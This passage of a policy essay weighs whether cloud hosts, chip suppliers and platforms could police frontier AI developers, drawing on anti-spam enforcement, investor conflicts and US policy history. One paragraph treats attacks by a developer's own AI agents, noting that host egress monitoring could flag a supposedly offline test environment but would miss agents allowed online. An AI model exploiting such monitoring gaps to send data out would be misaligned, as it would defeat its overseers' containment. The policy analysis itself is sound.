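A host can't see whether a model is safe. To find out what data the developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the host would need access to the developer's code and data, which hosts generally promise not to examine. Some chips have secure areas that might eventually let a developer prove these facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 this was still largely a research project.

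In the spam cases, a test purchase was enough to show that a shop sold pirated software, and a spam message was good evidence of an infected computer. A large training run, however, is not evidence that a developer is careless, so a cloud host would need a regulator or an auditor to tell it which customers to refuse.

Hosts may be more useful against attacks by a developer's own agents. They already measure the data that enters and leaves their computers, and Heim and colleagues expect a training run to exchange little with the internet. If a developer declared a test environment offline, its host could raise the alarm as soon as the environment started sending data out. This might catch the kind of mistake that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, but it wouldn't catch agents that were allowed online.

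### Hosts that own part of their customers

A frontier developer can't move work running on tens of thousands of chips as easily as a spammer can change a domain name. The comparison with banks therefore favours acting through cloud hosts when it comes to concentration and the difficulty of switching, but not incentives.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. If a host owned 20 per cent of a developer, and suspending the developer cut the developer's value by $50 billion, the host would lose $10 billion on its investment alone. Google, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, has the opposite incentive too, because it sells competing models and could gain customers if Anthropic had to stop. Chip suppliers have similar ties to developers. In November 2025, Nvidia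 agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, one of the world's largest users of computing power.

The host would also lose rent. If three hosts shared Anthropic's spending on computing equally, at the rate of the first half of 2026, each would give up about $500 million for each month it suspended the company, unless it could rent the chips to somebody else. A host would probably obey a legal order to suspend a customer, but it is unlikely to do so voluntarily on a suspicion. The banks that served spammers also profited from their customers and changed their behaviour only when the card networks threatened them with fines, but no private body has that kind of power over the big cloud companies.

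Some developers have no outside host that could refuse them service. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and xAI built its own supercomputer. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of computing power. That would stop a company from escaping the rules by calling itself its own supplier, but the company would be reporting on itself, which is the problem an intermediary was supposed to solve. A chip supplier could still refuse to sell to Meta, but Google designs its own AI chips.

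Released weights are the hardest to control through intermediaries. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, which the user can buy or rent anywhere. A distribution platform can delete the original file but not the copies people have downloaded. Cloud hosts and platforms can therefore do most about a dangerous open model before its release.

### Why not regulate the developer directly?

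Governments turned to internet providers because there were too many infected computers to deal with one by one, and brand owners turned to banks because the sellers were anonymous and often abroad. Neither reason applies to most frontier developers, which are few and well known. The Commerce Department, for example, dealt directly with Anthropic when it restricted exports of two of the company's models.

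Control through intermediaries makes more sense when a regulator can't easily find its target, such as a company that secretly trains a powerful model or a criminal who rents chips to run a modified open model. It could also help with foreign developers that depend on American chips or cloud services, but they may move to hosts in other countries, much as spammers moved from one bank to the next. Heim and colleagues accept that their plan needs several governments to adopt it.

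So far, governments have adopted little control through intermediaries. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make American hosts identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rule was final. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train the most expensive models, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law he signed the following year, SB 53, has no such requirement. The frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois also put their duties on developers rather than computing providers.

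Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it later loosened some of the limits. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud hosts that they might need a licence to let Chinese companies train models that the hosts knew were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These rules are meant to protect national security and don't make American developers more careful.

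A less ambitious rule would require hosts to keep records without asking them to judge anyone. A developer's incident reports depend on what it notices and chooses to disclose, but its host has separate records of when the computers ran and how much data they sent out. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, investigators could compare the two. The host would have to keep the records long enough, and the regulator would need the power to demand them, since a host that owns part of the developer has little reason to volunteer them.
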